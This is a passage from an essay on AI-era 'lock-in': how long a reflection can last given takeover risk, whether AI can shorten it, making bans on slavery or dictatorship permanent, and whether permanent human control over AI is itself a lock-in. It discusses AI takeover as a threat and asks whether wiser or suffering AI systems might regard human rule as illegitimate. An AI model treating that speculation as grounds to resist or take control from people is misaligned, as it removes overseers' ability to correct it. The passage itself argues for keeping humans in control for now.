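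The risk of a takeover favours a short reflection. At the invented rate used earlier, a 0.2 per cent chance of a takeover each year, the chance of getting through 10,000 years without one would be only about 1 in 500 million. At that rate, the longest worthwhile wait in the example of the two constitutions would be about 200 years. A reflection lasting thousands of years would need an authority that could keep the risk far lower, and that authority would be very like the caretaker.

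Torges doubts that AI can shorten all of this reflection. AI systems could help people learn facts faster, but he thinks reflection also involves changing what one values, which nobody else can do for them. If an AI system correctly told a man that after enough thought he would value a certain crystal structure above everything else, hearing this would not make him value it any more. Shortening the reflection to months would mean deferring to AI predictions of what people would want after thousands of years of thought. Torges expects that these wiser versions of people would seem extremely alien to those who had to live with their decisions.

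His argument is strongest if values are partly a matter of choice. If there are moral facts, AI could help people find them faster, though people would still have to care about them. Either way, if AI did almost all of the reflecting, the future would stay open for a few months and then be settled for people who had not done the reflecting themselves.

The people who organise a reflection would also influence its result. MacAskill wants collective debate to let better arguments win over time. The researcher Wei Dai replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that resolving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophy. Another reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing the stage before it.

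### Making good protections permanent

Some protections seem too important to put up for renewal. Few people would want a ban on slavery to lapse every 19 years. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that liberal democracy and humane values might need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. An institution could have a narrow goal, such as ensuring that people make major decisions democratically, and leave everything else to them.

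Option value can be a reason to make a ban permanent. A ban on slavery preserves the choices of people who would otherwise be slaves, and a ban on dictatorship preserves almost everyone's. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that respect for liberty gives nobody the right to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the liberty that was supposed to justify it.

Repealable bans are also fragile over long periods, since even a 0.1 per cent chance of repeal each year makes at least one repeal in 1,000 years more likely than not. People who are 99 per cent sure that slavery should never return may reasonably prefer a permanent ban, with a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake permanent, to a ban that can be repealed. A later generation might restore a ban that an earlier one repealed, but not if slaveholders had used AI to make the repeal permanent.

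The main objection is that people have been confident about terrible things. In March 1861, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Several states ratified it, but the Civil War intervened, and in 1865 the country abolished slavery instead. Many supporters of the 1861 amendment thought they were protecting the peace. If machines could have enforced the amendment forever, the country might have had no lawful way to undo it.

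One could argue that society should make permanent only the protections that preserve people's choices. That principle would have excluded this amendment, which took choices away, but people would still dispute whose choices count. For example, it is unclear whether a permanent ban on slavery would apply to an AI system that cannot refuse to work. Drafters who settled that question today would be fixing an answer on a subject that MacAskill thinks people are not yet wise enough to decide.

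A permanent ban on dictatorship also needs an enforcer able to defeat every would-be dictator, and anyone that strong could become a dictator. Dividing the job among several bodies would help, as long as nobody could take control of them all.

### Whether lasting human control is a lock-in

Keeping people in charge forever would also settle a major feature of the future. It would be a lock-in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition, because AI rule is a real possibility now and would become practically impossible. If AI systems became much wiser than people, or if they could suffer and far outnumbered people, they might see permanent human rule much as we see hereditary aristocracy.

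The usual reply is that one mistake is easier to correct than the other. People who stay in control can hand power to AI systems later, whereas AI systems that take control may never give it back. This supports keeping humans in control for now, for the same reason it makes sense not to flood the valley yet. It doesn't support a rule that people must never hand over power, because that rule would remove the option that made waiting worthwhile.

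Waiting may also harm those who have no say in it. If AI systems can suffer, they could be mistreated throughout a century of human deliberation about their rights, and nobody could undo that mistreatment. People would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be deciding when their own rule should end.
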